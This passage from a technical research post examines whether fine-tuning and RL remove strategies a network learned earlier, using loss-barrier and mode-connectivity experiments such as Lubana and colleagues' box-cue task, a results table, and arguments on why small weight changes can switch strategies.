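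A simple curved path of low loss connected networks that used the box with networks that used the object. Straight lines between them crossed barriers of high loss, even after the researchers matched up the units. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must use different mechanisms if such matching can't remove the barrier between them. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

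They then asked whether more training could remove a network's reliance on the box. They first trained the networks on images, 60% of which had a box, and then on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows the networks' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and after a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights. This method also encourages the network to represent images with and without boxes in the same way.

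| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box in the correct position, object swapped | 83.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could recognise objects without a box, but it still followed the box whenever there was one. Its score of 75.7% does not reflect this. The fine-tuning images had no boxes, so the network's reliance on them never caused an error that training could correct. RL might preserve a habit learned by imitation for the same reason, if its training problems never trigger the habit.

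With small or medium learning rates, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and kept using the box. With a large rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. The barrier method worked less well on a version of the task with 100 kinds of object, where accuracy was 65.0% with a correct box and 36.4% with a random one.

### What happens to the weights during RL?

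All of these tests used supervised training, so they don't show whether RL runs from different imitation starts end in the same weight basin. To find out, researchers could run the ideal experiment described at the beginning and look for barriers between the final models, including models from repeated runs with the same start. None of the RL studies discussed so far reports this test.

The nearest results give reasons to expect low barriers. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) fine-tuned versions of a language model from successive stages of pre-training on the same task. Performance did not drop significantly along the straight lines between the fine-tuned models, so they probably shared a basin despite the extra pre-training. *DiLoCo* (2023) notes that researchers in several fields, including RL from human feedback, where the reward reflects people's preferences, have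 averaged models fine-tuned from a common start. Averaging would help little if the average fell on a high barrier. But neither result concerns models that learned different strategies before RL.

There is more evidence about the directions in which RL moves the weights. A weight matrix can be split into components, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction with a certain strength. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, RL mainly rotates these directions. The survey also describes work in which imitation rotated the directions of the strongest components and made the model worse on unfamiliar tasks. RL partly reversed both effects, but could not fully restore performance if the model had badly overfitted during imitation.

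Another study in the survey looked at the total change RL made to each weight matrix. The strongest components of this change accounted for almost all the gain in reasoning and grew in a nearly straight line during training. If that holds for the weights as a whole, the start and end of a single RL run are probably linearly connected, because the intermediate checkpoints work and lie close to the line between them. Two runs from different starts could still move along separate lines with a barrier between them.

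The starting point also affects how far the weights move. Zhang and colleagues report that the weights move less during RL when the model was first trained with PEAR. A shorter distance could mean that the model needed fewer changes or that RL had less effect on it.

A connectivity test for reasoning models would also need a definition of a barrier. Suppose blending two models lowers the chance that each token is sound from 99.99% to 99.9%. The average loss per token would hardly change, but the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a mistake would fall from about 90% to 37%. The test could therefore show almost no barrier in the imitation loss and a large one in the reward.

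### Why weights are a poor guide to strategy

A small change in the weights can greatly change which strategy a model uses. Suppose the model's first word, "Pretend" or "Try", determines whether it uses the exchange method or guess-and-check. Raising the probability of "Pretend" from 10% to 90% raises its log-odds by about 4.4. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of 4,000 internal signals, each with a strength of 1, changing every weight by 0.0011 in the right direction is enough. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the log-odds by about 0.07.

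Results from real models also suggest that small changes can matter. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers froze a base model's weights and trained a rank-1 adapter, which adds one component to each matrix it modifies. This was enough to bring out reasoning behaviour. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the added component is defined by 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the matrix itself.

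A low-loss path between two models also doesn't mean that they use the same strategy. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between their two clusters along which the loss on ordinary examples stayed almost constant, while the loss on misleading examples rose and fell. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even a straight path is not conclusive. For example, a model might add up two signals, one from the box and one from the object. With weights of (1, 0) it uses only the box, and with (0, 1) only the object. If the signals always agree during training, both models classify every training image correctly, and so does every model on the straight line between them. They differ only when the signals conflict, such as when an image of a cat has its box in the position for a plane.

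The same can happen with RL. In the two-strategy model described earlier, if both strategies are equally reliable, the expected reward is the same however often the model uses each one. A straight line of constant reward can then connect a model that nearly always uses the exchange method to one that nearly always guesses and checks. These models are in the same basin even though they hardly ever solve a problem the same way.

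If the exchange method is more reliable, the reward rises all the way along the line towards it, so there is still no barrier. But if the model rarely uses the exchange method at first, the method may take longer to become common than an ordinary training run lasts. The model would then keep its original strategy even without a barrier in the weights.
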